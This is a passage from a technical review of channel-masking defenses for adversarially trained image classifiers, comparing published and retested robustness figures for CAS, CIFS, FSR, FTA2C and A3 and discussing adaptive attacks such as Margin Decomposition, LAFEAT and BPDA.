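Bai and colleagues acknowledged that large margins might cause a problem called imbalanced gradients, which Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, had described a few months earlier. Xingjun Ma is an author of both papers. The margin loss has two terms, and so does its gradient:

$$\nabla_x\,(z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x(-z_y),$$

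where $z_y$ is the score of the true class and $z_{\max}$ the highest score among the others. When the two terms pull in opposite directions, the larger one decides where the attack goes, and this can be the wrong way.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional input that starts at 0 and that the attacker may move between −2 and +2. The true class's score falls steeply towards +2, so an attack using the margin loss moves the input there. But the rival class's score falls as well, and the prediction at +2 is still correct. The adversarial example is at −2, and the attacker would have found it by following the rival class's score alone.

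Their Margin Decomposition attack therefore begins with one term at a time. With $K$ steps in total, the loss at step $k$ is

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} z_{\max} \ \text{or} \ -z_y & \text{if } k < K',\\ z_{\max} - z_y & \text{if } k \ge K'.\end{cases}$$

The attack restarts several times from random points, switching between the two single terms at each restart. The first stage is meant to escape the misleading direction, and the second continues the attack with the full margin. Six of 17 defenses lost at least two points more than under the best previous single attack. On four defenses with highly imbalanced gradients, plain PGD did more damage with $z_{\max}$ alone than with the whole margin loss.

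Bai and colleagues ran this attack on networks with CAS, once against the auxiliary classifier's loss (the CAS loss) alone and once against the joint loss. The last two columns repeat figures from the first table for comparison.

| Training | Margin Decomposition, no CAS | Margin Decomposition, CAS loss | Margin Decomposition, joint loss | PGD-20, joint loss | AutoAttack with CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
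| AT | 43.35 | 46.27 | 49.56 | 48.88 | 44.74 |
| TRADES | 48.47 | 53.51 | 55.53 | 55.99 | 48.38 |
| MART | 46.99 | 49.89 | 55.75 | 54.37 | 46.39 |

They concluded that CAS is robust to the attack because every figure was higher with CAS than without it. But the attack on the joint loss, which was supposed to be the adaptive one, was two to six points weaker than the attack on the CAS loss alone, so adding the final prediction to the attacker's objective weakened the attack. For adversarial training and MART, Margin Decomposition on the joint loss was weaker than ordinary PGD-20. Under the stronger attack, the gain from adding CAS to adversarial training shrinks from 6.2 points to 2.9.

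A likely reason is an imbalance between the two classifiers. The attacker can learn how to change the mask only from the auxiliary term, and in a joint margin loss the large final margin may outweigh that term. Cross-entropy has less of this problem because its gradient fades when the final prediction is very confident, so the auxiliary term dominates. This would also explain why PGD-20 did so much better than C&W. Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they did not report Margin Decomposition against the final output alone.

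With adversarial training, accuracy was 47.99% under an ordinary PGD-20 attack on the auxiliary classifier and 48.88% under the joint attack on the whole network. The lower figure appears to be the auxiliary classifier's own accuracy, because its accuracy on clean images also differed. Bai and colleagues took this result as evidence that the module itself is robust, but it could equally have been a reason to make the module the attack's main target.

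### FSR on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Kim and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with ten-step PGD for 100 epochs. Their attacks were FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and 30-step C&W. They reported an "Ensemble" figure as well, which counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is sensible because a defense can't score well on it just by blocking one kind of loss. They do not say whether the figures come from the best or the last checkpoint. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without and with FSR.

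| Data and training | Clean | PGD-20 | Ensemble | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AT | 85.02 → 81.46 | 48.22 → 52.47 | 45.51 → 48.34 | 44.11 → 46.41 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 86.31 → 84.49 | 50.74 → 52.27 | 47.89 → 49.28 | 46.81 → 48.45 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 82.73 → 83.28 | 50.88 → 54.80 | 45.98 → 48.36 | 44.27 → 46.55 |
| SVHN, AT | 91.21 → 91.28 | 40.85 → 43.94 | 37.41 → 38.81 | not reported |
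| SVHN, TRADES | 90.99 → 91.39 | 47.12 → 51.49 | 42.99 → 46.17 | not reported |
| SVHN, MART | 90.50 → 89.87 | 43.61 → 46.51 | 40.07 → 42.40 | not reported |

The FSR abstract reports an improvement of "up to 8.57%". That figure comes from a VGG16 trained with TRADES on SVHN, whose accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 45.99% to 54.56% with FSR. A hundred steps reduced the accuracy with FSR to 47.81%, so twenty steps were too few for this network. The gain on the Ensemble measure was 4.8 points, and there is no AutoAttack result for this network.

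In *Supplementary Materials*, Kim, Cho and colleagues extended the tests to other datasets and a larger network. The average Ensemble gain for a ResNet-18 was 2.08 points on Tiny ImageNet but only 0.67 on CIFAR-100. They suspected that the CIFAR-100 gain was smaller because the images are too small to distinguish similar classes such as "boy" and "man". With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the gains were between 1.3 and 2.1 points.

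FSR's AutoAttack gains on CIFAR-10, between 1.6 and 2.3 points, are more convincing than those for CAS. They are close to its Ensemble gains, and C&W accuracy with FSR was only about three points above AutoAttack accuracy, a gap similar to that for plain adversarial training. In the 2026 retests by Gonçalves and colleagues, FSR was still slightly ahead of the plain network under AutoAttack in most settings, while CAS was behind it in all of them.

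Kim and colleagues describe FSR's loss of accuracy on clean images as small, but with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 it was 3.6 points, more than the 2.3 points gained under AutoAttack. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, FSR lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points and raised accuracy on the Ensemble measure by 0.95. Adversarial training methods already differ in how much clean accuracy they trade for robustness, so a comparison at equal clean accuracy would have been fairer. Plain TRADES on CIFAR-10 had both higher clean accuracy and higher AutoAttack accuracy than ordinary adversarial training with FSR.

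### The gradient-masking checks for FSR

Kim and colleagues ran three checks based on the list by Athalye and colleagues, and FSR passed all of them. White-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones. Accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and as the perturbation limit grew, and it reached zero when there was no limit. The supplement has no test with random sampling.

The black-box comparison is the least reassuring. With adversarial training and FSR, C&W reduced accuracy to 49.44% and NAttack to 52.65%, so the white-box attack was stronger, as it should be. With TRADES and FSR, the figures were 49.92% and 50.43%, a difference too small to mean much when NAttack uses only 1,000 images. All three plain networks would have failed the check that the white-box attack is stronger. With plain adversarial training, NAttack reduced accuracy to 39.55%, far below the 47.38% under C&W and even below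 the 44.11% under AutoAttack.

NAttack was the strongest attack on the plain network but became weaker than C&W once FSR was added. FSR raised accuracy by 13 points under NAttack but by only 2.3 points under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues present the larger gain as a strength, but it resembles the pattern in the CAS results, on a smaller scale. If the module disrupts a black-box attack, that attack can't be used to check whether the white-box attacks are also failing.

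A defense can pass such checks and still mask gradients. Popovic and colleagues showed this with Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise of a learned strength to a network's weights or activations. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five symptoms. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, noise in the weights raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, more than six points below that of the network without noise.

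FSR has no randomness at test time, so that attack would not expose it. But the checks have a more general weakness, because they compare attacks with one another and all of these attacks may miss the same adversarial examples. PGD can do more damage with every added step and still miss a much better direction. Ma and colleagues argue that this is why the usual checks fail to detect imbalanced gradients. With CAS, for example, accuracy under PGD-20 fell steadily as the limit rose, and white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, yet the C&W attack missed adversarial examples for nearly a fifth of the test images.

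An attack on FSR's scores would have tested it better. None of the attacks that Kim and colleagues describe in the paper or supplement targets the mask, the separation loss or the recalibration loss. The white-box attacks take gradients through the mask, but their objective depends only on the final prediction. An attacker with full knowledge of FSR could try to make the Separation Net give high scores to activations that favour a wrong class, or use the auxiliary classifier from training to maximize the separation and recalibration losses. Bai and colleagues had at least included the auxiliary classifier in their attack on CAS.

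## Attacks aimed at the scoring module

An attacker can beat CAS by fooling its auxiliary classifier, because that classifier picks the mask and the last layer tends to produce the same prediction. An attack on the final output alone has difficulty exploiting this weakness. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose how much weight to put on the modules relative to the final output, and the accuracy of the same CAS network ranged from 43% to 88% depending on that weight.

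### Why attacks on the final output miss

The CAS mask changes only when the auxiliary classifier's top class changes. This discrete choice contributes nothing to the gradient, so PGD on the final loss treats all 512 multipliers as constants. k-Winners-Take-All used a similar discrete choice in every layer.

An invented network has three channels, which respond to slit pupils, fur and floppy ears. The auxiliary classifier and the last layer both use the weights (2, 1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1, 2) for "dog". A photograph of a cat produces the activations (1, 0.5, 0.8). The auxiliary classifier scores "cat" at 2.5 and "dog" at 2.1, a lead of 0.4. The module then multiplies the activations by the cat weights and passes on (2, 0.5, 0). The last layer computes 4.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", so the lead grows to 4.0. The table shows how these values change as an attack alters the image.

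| Slit pupils, fur, floppy ears | Auxiliary lead of "cat" | Final lead of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 0.95, 0.50, 0.94 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
| 0.85, 0.50, 1.05 | −0.40 | −4.2 |

In the middle row the attack has almost succeeded, yet the final lead has barely moved. While the cat mask is in place, the two leads are

$$\text{final} = 4\,a_{\text{pupils}}, \qquad \text{auxiliary} = 2\,(a_{\text{pupils}} - a_{\text{ears}}).$$

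The final lead does not depend on floppy ears, because the cat mask multiplies that channel by zero. The lead's gradient therefore points only towards weakening the slit pupils, although strengthening the floppy ears would bring the flip closer just as fast. If the attacker can change each activation by at most 0.15, an attack on the final loss reaches (0.85, 0.5, 0.8), which the network still classifies as a cat with a lead of 3.4. An attack on the auxiliary loss reaches (0.85, 0.5, 0.95) and flips both predictions to "dog".

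Adding the two losses together does not always solve the problem. In a real network the attacker changes pixels, and every pixel affects many channels. A pixel change might lower the slit-pupil activation by 0.01 and the floppy-ear activation by 0.015. This would reduce the final lead by 0.04 but increase the auxiliary lead by 0.01, moving the image further from the flip. An attack that adds the two margins would still make this change, because their sum falls by 0.03. Cross-entropy instead weights a change in each lead by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. That probability is about 1.8% for the final output and 40% for the auxiliary classifier, so the auxiliary lead dominates and the attack steps the other way. This could be why C&W, which uses a margin loss, did so much worse than PGD-20 in the designers' own tests.

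### Letting the attacker choose the weight

Yan and colleagues used ten-step PGD to train three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs: a plain one, one with CAS and one with CIFS. They attacked the defended networks using the joint loss from CIFS training, in which a larger $\beta$ shifts weight from the final output to the modules. Bai and colleagues had kept $\beta$ at its training value, but Yan and colleagues tried seven values. At $\beta=0$ the attack uses only the final output, and at $\beta=\infty$ it uses only the two modules, together or one at a time.

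The plain network was 84.56% accurate on clean images, 55.11% under FGSM, 46.62% under PGD-20, 45.95% under C&W and 44.72% under PGD-100. Clean accuracy was 86.73% with CAS and 83.86% with CIFS. The table gives the accuracy of CAS and CIFS under attack, in per cent.

| Attack weight β | CAS, FGSM | CAS, PGD-20 | CAS, C&W | CAS, PGD-100 | CIFS, FGSM | CIFS, PGD-20 | CIFS, C&W | CIFS, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
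| 0 (final output only) | 83.17 | 88.45 | 88.52 | 88.24 | 60.58 | 52.64 | 51.32 | 49.94 |
| 0.1 | 58.61 | 61.36 | 85.51 | 62.40 | 58.86 | 51.40 | 50.88 | 49.42 |
| 1 | 56.36 | 52.86 | 62.34 | 56.02 | 59.20 | 51.28 | 50.16 | 48.74 |
| 2 | 56.06 | 49.76 | 54.94 | 50.62 | 59.24 | 51.23 | 50.28 | 48.79 |
| 10 | 56.03 | 47.47 | 49.35 | 47.70 | 59.35 | 51.27 | 50.70 | 48.70 |
| 100 | 56.02 | 47.04 | 48.36 | 46.74 | 59.38 | 51.41 | 51.04 | 48.80 |
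| ∞ (both modules) | 56.02 | 47.06 | 48.31 | 46.55 | 59.43 | 51.45 | 51.08 | 48.82 |
| ∞ (first module) | 55.99 | 45.29 | 44.18 | 43.22 | 61.06 | 54.96 | 53.83 | 52.82 |
| ∞ (second module) | 82.68 | 87.87 | 87.79 | 87.72 | 60.03 | 52.30 | 50.92 | 50.03 |

CAS scored 88.24% when PGD-100 attacked only the final output, higher than its accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 43.22%, below the plain network's, when the same attack targeted only the first module. At $\beta=2$, CAS would have appeared to beat the plain network by 5.9 points.

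Yan and colleagues do not explain how an attack could raise accuracy, but the negative multipliers in CAS may be responsible. Suppose two channels have weights (1, −1) for "cat" and (−1, 1) for "dog", again the same in the auxiliary classifier and the last layer. A photograph of a dog with activations (1, 0.9) gets the cat mask by mistake. The mask makes the second activation negative, so the last layer gives "cat" a lead of 2 × (1 + 0.9) = 3.8. An attack on the final loss raises both activations to increase this lead. If the second activation overtakes the first, the auxiliary classifier switches to "dog", which corrects the network's mistake.

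The attack on the second module failed because that module receives channels the first one has already masked, so its loss provides no more information about the first mask than the final loss does. This also explains why attacking both modules together did less damage than attacking the first one alone.

Two other patterns in the CAS columns fit the worked example. With $\beta$ between 0.1 and 10, PGD-100 did less damage than PGD-20 despite taking five times as many steps, because extra steps don't help when the gradient points in the wrong direction. PGD-100 did more damage only when the modules had nearly all the weight. C&W also did less damage than PGD-20 at $\beta=0.1$, leaving accuracy at 85.51% compared with 61.36%. It did clearly more damage than PGD-20 only when the first module was the sole target, where no other margin could outweigh that module's own.

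The SVHN results cover only the most damaging weight for each attack. The next table shows them with CIFAR-10 results chosen the same way and results from a reduced AutoAttack.

| ResNet-18, worst result over the weights | Plain | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, FGSM | 65.87 | 65.24 | 66.24 |
| SVHN, PGD-20 | 50.35 | 48.47 | 52.02 |
| SVHN, C&W | 47.89 | 46.15 | 50.13 |
| SVHN, PGD-100 | 45.81 | 43.75 | 47.49 |
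| SVHN, PGD-100, best checkpoint | 47.59 | 46.39 | 48.36 |
| SVHN, AutoAttack (reduced) | 40.60 | 39.30 | 42.10 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-100 | 44.72 | 43.22 | 48.70 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-100, best checkpoint | 49.47 | 45.69 | 49.76 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (reduced) | 44.00 | 42.70 | 46.20 |

CAS is less accurate than the plain network in every row. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, its accuracy under PGD-100 was 59.51%, compared with 60.99% for the plain network.

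The size of these deficits may not be reliable. Yan and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own defense, and their CAS network had two modules, while Bai and colleagues got their best ResNet-18 results with one. The two groups also got different results from the same kind of attack. When Bai and colleagues ran PGD-20 on their single module alone, CAS scored 1.5 points above adversarial training, but in the retest, the corresponding attack on the first module put it 1.3 points below. Neither group reports how much results vary between training runs, so it is unclear whether CAS does slight harm or has no effect. Either way, its apparent gain of several points was not a gain in robustness, because it disappears when the attacker changes one number.

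CIFS kept 48.70% accuracy under the most damaging PGD-100 setting in the sweep, four points above the plain network, but most of that lead comes from the plain network overfitting late in training. At the best checkpoints, the lead on CIFAR-10 is 0.3 points, so stopping training early achieves much the same without a module. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, CIFS was 4.4 points ahead at the end of training (51.51% against 47.08%) but 2.1 points behind at the best checkpoint (52.03% against 54.17%). Yan and colleagues suggest that CIFS limits overfitting by suppressing redundant channels, and that this may also reduce the larger network's capacity.

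The gain also depends on the training method. CIFS raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 45.35% to 49.52% with friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples, but lowered it from 48.83% to 43.65% with TRADES.

### Why CIFS barely responds to the weight

The accuracy of CIFS under PGD-100 stays between 48.70% and 49.94% when the attack's targets include both modules or the final output. If the attacker ignores the modules completely, accuracy is little more than a percentage point higher than under the strongest of these attacks.

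The cat and dog example suggests why. With the top two classes, CIFS adds the weights for "cat" and "dog", which gives every channel a relevance of 2, and the softmax mask multiplies each by one third. The final lead becomes

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,(a_{\text{pupils}} - a_{\text{ears}}),$$

exactly one third of the probe's lead. Its gradient points towards both useful changes, weaker slit pupils and stronger floppy ears. The final loss and the probe loss now lead the attacker the same way, so the weight between them hardly matters. Of course, the mask does nothing useful in this example either, because there are only two classes. With ten, it would still weaken channels that are irrelevant to both cats and dogs.

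If CIFS uses only the top class, it has some of the same problems as CAS. The softmax of the cat weights is about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), and the final lead is 1.19, compared with 0.4 for the probe. At (0.95, 0.5, 0.94), just before the flip, the final lead is still 1.09. Unlike in CAS, the gradient reaches the floppy-ear channel, but it is seven times weaker there than on the slit-pupil channel.

Yan and colleagues compared one, two and three classes under PGD-20. The table's first three result columns are for clean images and an attack on the probe alone, and the last is for the joint attack at its most damaging weight.

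| Classes used | Clean | Probe's accuracy, probe attacked | Final accuracy, probe attacked | Final accuracy, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.63 | 47.24 | 47.24 | 47.24 |
| 2 | 83.86 | 48.72 | 54.96 | 51.23 |
| 3 | 83.49 | 47.59 | 55.39 | 49.91 |

With one class, the joint attack does no more damage than an attack on the probe alone, because fooling the probe is enough to fool the network. The one-class version was three points more accurate than the plain network on clean images but only 0.6 points more robust under PGD-20, so nearly all of the protection against that attack comes from using a second class.

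With two classes, the rise from 48.72% to 54.96% overstates how well the later layers correct the probes' mistakes. The 54.96% also comes from attacking only the first module, and attacking both modules left 51.45%.

Yan and colleagues argue that CIFS is safer with two classes because an attacker has to search exhaustively for the right loss. Their own search had nine settings, and one PGD-20 run over the whole CIFAR-10 test set took them 56 seconds, so the full search takes less than ten minutes.

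### What the sweep leaves out

The sweep uses one weight for the entire test set, but a real attacker can choose the best weight for each image. Several settings are almost equally effective against CIFS, and they may succeed on different images. Counting an image as robust only if it withstands all nine settings could lower the 48.70% but not raise it. The paper does not report this stricter figure.

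All the attacks in the sweep are untargeted, so they push the image away from its true class but not towards a particular wrong class. The probe's loss may then push an image of a cat towards "dog" while the final loss pushes it towards "deer", and the two partly cancel out. A targeted attack would use the same wrong class for both losses and try each wrong class in turn.

CIFS also depends on the true class staying among the probe's top two, and none of these attacks sets out to remove it. Cross-entropy rewards any drop in the true class's probability, whether the class ends up second or third. An attack on the ranking would maximize

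$$q_{(2)}(x+\delta) - q_y(x+\delta),$$

where $q_y$ is the probe's score for the true class and $q_{(2)}$ the second-highest score among the wrong classes. Once this difference is positive, CIFS builds its mask from two wrong classes. The finding that the true class usually stays in the top two came from ordinary PGD-20 on a plain network, so it says little about an attacker who wants to push it out.

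Finally, the attacker can restore the missing gradient through the mask. In CAS, this would mean replacing the weights of the top class, on the backward pass only, with an average over all classes:

$$\bar m_k(x) = \sum_c \hat p_c(x)\,M_{k,c},$$

where $\hat p_c$ is the auxiliary classifier's probability for class $c$ and $M_{k,c}$ its weight for channel $k$ and that class. This is a form of BPDA, the technique that broke Stochastic Activation Pruning. In the cat example, the gradient of the final lead was 4 for slit pupils and 0 for floppy ears. With the averaged mask it is about 5.9 and −5.1, so even an attack on the final output would find the right direction. The same substitution could work for CIFS, where a linear probe gives a mask with no gradient at all. The two-layer probe probably has the same problem if it uses ReLU, because its relevances are then constant over small regions.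 BPDA can also make an attack worse, so it would need testing.

Some evidence suggests that the sweep missed adversarial examples. Under AutoAttack, CIFS had 46.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.5 points below the sweep's worst result, even though Yan and colleagues used only two of the attack's components, Auto-PGD and Square Attack. They ran it on 2,000 images instead of 10,000, so sampling could account for part of the difference. In that test, CIFS led the plain network by 2.2 points, or 44 images. The sweep varied only one weight, which makes it a single strategy, and Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have been enough against all thirteen defenses they broke.

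### LAFEAT and attacks on intermediate features

Attackers can train their own auxiliary classifier even when the defender doesn't supply one. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) reported that the intermediate layers of adversarially trained networks remain highly vulnerable even when the network as a whole resists attacks on its input. It proposed an attack through those layers that was about as effective as PGD.

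Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*, developed the idea into a stronger attack called LAFEAT. The attacker freezes the network and trains a small linear classifier on the pooled channels of each residual block, much like the one in CAS. The attack then combines the class scores of one such classifier, $z^{\text{lat}}$, with those of the final output, $z^{\text{out}}$:

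$$z = \lambda\,\frac{z^{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{z^{\text{lat}}}{\sigma_{\text{lat}}},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the lead of the true class over its strongest rival in that set of scores. PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size maximizes the cross-entropy loss of $z$. When the intermediate classifier already gives the wrong answer, the attack sets $\lambda=1$ and concentrates on the final output. It tries several values of $\lambda$ on each image, then targets each wrong class in turn, and stops as soon as the image is misclassified. In most of the networks, the next-to-last residual block was the most useful one to attack.

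Yu and colleagues tested LAFEAT on 20 published defenses for CIFAR-10 and four for CIFAR-100. It reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 24, with fewer passes through the network in the worst case (6,000 per image against 8,300). The difference was tiny for sound defenses. TRADES, for example, kept 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.98% under LAFEAT. The difference was larger for some weak defenses. Adversarial interpolation kept 73.13% under ordinary PGD, 36.45% under AutoAttack and 35.24% under LAFEAT. For a defense that uses manifold regularization, the figures were 77.68%, 1.35% and 0.22%. Attacks on the final output can thus fail badly even on networks without a channel mask, but AutoAttack had already found most of the adversarial examples that PGD missed.

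Neither CAS nor CIFS was among the 24. LAFEAT looks well suited to CAS, since dividing each set of scores by its own lead removes the imbalance that hampers C&W. In the cat example, if the attacker treats the leads as fixed during each step, the final output contributes a gradient of 1 on slit pupils, while the auxiliary classifier contributes 5 on slit pupils and −5 on floppy ears. LAFEAT would need a change for CIFS, because it drops the intermediate classifier once that classifier's top class is wrong, even though the true class may then be second and still shape the mask.

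LAFEAT also suggested a defense. Yu and colleagues trained two wide residual networks with PGD. In one of them, they added classifiers to the residual blocks and trained these to withstand the attack too. That network did better against every attack they tried, including those that used only the final output. CAS and CIFS also train such classifiers, so some of their effect could come from the extra training signal rather than the mask.

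### What an attack on FSR, FTA2C or A3 would target

A limited literature search found no attack built specifically for FSR, FTA2C or A3. These defenses lack the discrete switch that makes CAS easy to expose, so an attacker would have to target other parts.

For FSR, an attacker could use the auxiliary classifier $h$ from training against both the robust part $f^+$ and the repaired part $\tilde f^-$ of the feature map, by maximizing

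$$\mathrm{CE}(p, y) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(f^+), y\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(\tilde f^-), y\big),$$

with a separate choice of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each image. To get a usable gradient through the steep mask, the attacker could keep the real mask, $\sigma(10r)$, on the forward pass and use $\sigma(r)$ on the backward pass. At a score of 1, the slope of $\sigma(r)$ is more than 400 times larger.

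FTA2C aligns the features of a clean image with those of its attacked copy. An attack could therefore maximize the distance between the repaired features of the two, or move the attacked image's features towards those of an image from another class. If the repair network fails to restore these features, FTA2C has learned the alignment only for the attacks used in training.

A3's results already give reason for suspicion. Gonçalves and colleagues checked a ResNet-18 for gradient masking in three ways. Accuracy fell as they increased PGD from 1 to 200 steps and as they raised the perturbation limit from 2/255 to 64/255, and Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. None of these attacks targeted the mask. On CIFAR-10, A3's accuracy was 57.01% under PGD-100 but 47.28% under AutoAttack, a difference of 9.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the plain network.

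The variants they tested suggest that the scaling step and the mask are the cause. Replacing the logarithms in A3's scaling factor with a plain ratio lowered accuracy by 7.5 points under PGD-100 but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack. Replacing the smooth mask with a hard on/off one lowered it by 6.9 and 0.5 points, respectively. So the logarithms and the smooth mask mostly make the network harder for PGD to attack, and add little protection against AutoAttack, which is stronger.

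The hard mask blocks the gradient completely, yet PGD did more damage to the network that used it. The networks were trained separately and may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the gradient through A3's smooth mask misleads the attacker. If so, the attacker should do the opposite of the remedy for CAS and either hold the mask constant on the backward pass or compute gradients with the module switched off, as Dhillon and Carlini did against Stochastic Activation Pruning.

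## Side-by-side tests of retrained defenses

In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues retrained CAS, CIFS, FSR and FTA2C with the official code and recommended settings, and compared them with a plain network and their own module, A3. They tested all 18 combinations of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), two networks (ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10) and three training methods (plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART). Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS were less accurate than the plain network in all 18 combinations. FSR was more accurate than the plain network in 14 and less accurate in four.

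### Results in the 18 settings

The table gives percentages for one setting, ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The Ensemble measure is the one used in the FSR tests.

| Module | Clean | PGD-20 | Ensemble | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04 | 49.12 | 46.05 | 44.28 |
| CAS | 82.45 | 50.02 | 46.97 | 43.40 |
| CIFS | 80.62 | 51.30 | 47.55 | 43.65 |
| FSR | 82.78 | 51.45 | 47.67 | 45.92 |
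| FTA2C | 82.35 | 52.03 | 47.14 | 45.42 |
| A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 51.04 | 47.28 |

Every module beats the plain network under PGD-20 and on the Ensemble measure, but CAS and CIFS fall behind it under AutoAttack. In the 18 other settings, CIFS beat the plain network 13 times under PGD-20, 10 times on the Ensemble measure and never under AutoAttack. For CAS the counts were 10, 6 and 0. A researcher who used only PGD-20 would have concluded that both modules usually help. FSR's counts hardly changed, at 13, 13 and 14.

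The next table gives each module's gain or loss under AutoAttack, in percentage points relative to the plain network.

| Module | Settings above plain | Average change | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0 of 18 | −1.25 | −2.13 | −0.68 |
| CIFS | 0 of 18 | −1.11 | −1.82 | −0.51 |
| FSR | 14 of 18 | +0.21 | −1.80 | +1.64 |
| FTA2C | 11 of 18 | +0.13 | −1.63 | +1.70 |
| A3 | 18 of 18 | +2.28 | +0.87 | +4.26 |

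Gonçalves and colleagues give no error bars and do not say whether they trained any network more than once. With 10,000 test images, sampling alone gives each figure a standard error of about half a point, so many of the individual differences could be chance. CAS lost in all eighteen settings, which chance could not explain if the settings were independent. But the settings share the same code, so one mistake in setting up CAS could have lowered all of its results.

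Accuracy on clean images gives some reason to suspect that the CAS and CIFS retrained by Gonçalves and colleagues differ in some way from the published ones. Bai and colleagues found that CAS raised this accuracy by 2.5 points on a ResNet-18, and Yan and colleagues, who had no reason to favor CAS, found a rise of 2.2. In the 2026 tests, CAS lowered it in all 18 settings, by 2.6 points in the one most like the earlier experiments. CIFS lowered it by 4.4 points in that setting, compared with 0.7 in its designers' tests. Gonçalves and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

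FSR's small average gain comes entirely from CIFAR-10, where it was ahead in all six settings, by an average of 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the average change was about zero, with losses of 1.4 and 1.8 points for the larger network on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 gains for a ResNet-18 were smaller than Kim and colleagues had reported: 1.6 points instead of 2.3 with plain adversarial training, 0.5 instead of 1.6 with TRADES, and 0.3 instead of 2.3 with MART. The MART gain was smaller mainly because the network without FSR scored higher in 2026 (45.88%) than in 2023 (44.27%), while the scores of the two FSR networks differed by only 0.4 points.

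FTA2C was ahead in all six TRADES settings but behind in seven of the other twelve. That is a weak result for a method that nearly doubles the size of a ResNet-18.

RiFT, a useful comparison for FSR, fine-tunes an adversarially trained network without adding a module. Two of its 18 results repeat figures from other rows of the table, evidently by a copying error. RiFT scored higher than FSR under AutoAttack in ten of the remaining 16 settings. Fine-tuning the existing weights therefore did about as well as FSR's separation and repair.

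### The same scrutiny for A3

Gonçalves and colleagues designed A3 and had an interest in its success. They chose its settings and its position in the network by measuring accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but left the rival modules at their designers' recommended settings. A3 reached the 47.28% in the table when placed after the last block of a ResNet-18, but only 36.87% when placed in the last two blocks together, more than seven points below the plain network.

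In the setting used to tune A3, its score was 11.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, while the plain network's was 4.8 points lower. A3's lead over the plain network therefore shrank from 9.5 points under PGD-20 to 3.0 under AutoAttack. Averaged over all 18 settings, the lead shrank from 4.2 points to 2.3.

A large difference between two attacks shows that the weaker one is unreliable, but the 3.0-point gain could still be real. It is the most consistent gain in the comparison, although most of it remained when Gonçalves and colleagues switched the trained module off. They are not quite right that A3 has the highest AutoAttack accuracy with all three training methods. With WideResNet-34-10 on Tiny ImageNet, EMFF, which combines features from several layers according to their estimated uncertainty, beat A3 by 0.9 points with TRADES and 0.7 with MART.

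### Three AutoAttack figures for CAS

Three groups have now used AutoAttack to compare a ResNet-18 trained with CAS to one trained with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10. One found that CAS raised accuracy under attack by 2.8 points, and the other two found that it lowered accuracy by 1.3 and 0.9 points. All three cut the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 but then trained for different lengths of time.

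| Test | Version of AutoAttack | Epochs after the last cut | Plain | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2021 | Full | 110 | 41.90 | 44.74 | not tested |
| Yan and colleagues, 2021 | Two of the four attacks, 2,000 images | 30 | 44.00 | 42.70 | 46.20 |
| Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026 | Full | 10 | 44.28 | 43.40 | 43.65 |

The plain network's results vary between groups about as much as the CAS network's, but in the opposite direction. The longer a group kept training after the last learning-rate cut, the worse its plain network did, which is what overfitting would produce. Bai and colleagues trained by far the longest and had the weakest plain network. Compared with the plain network of Gonçalves and colleagues, their CAS network would have led by 0.5 points instead of 2.8.

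The other differences between the tests matter less. Yan and colleagues found a loss of 1.3 points, which is 26 images out of 2,000, and their sample adds visible noise. For example, the plain version of a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, scored slightly higher under their AutoAttack on the sample (47.20%) than under PGD-100 on the whole test set (47.08%), although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. Their CAS network also had two modules instead of one. Together, the three tests are consistent with CAS having no effect or doing slight harm, and the one clear gain depends on a baseline that had trained for too long.

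### CIFS and overfitting

The gap between the two AutoAttack results for CIFS (46.20% and 43.65%) needs a different explanation, because the plain networks agree to within 0.3 points.

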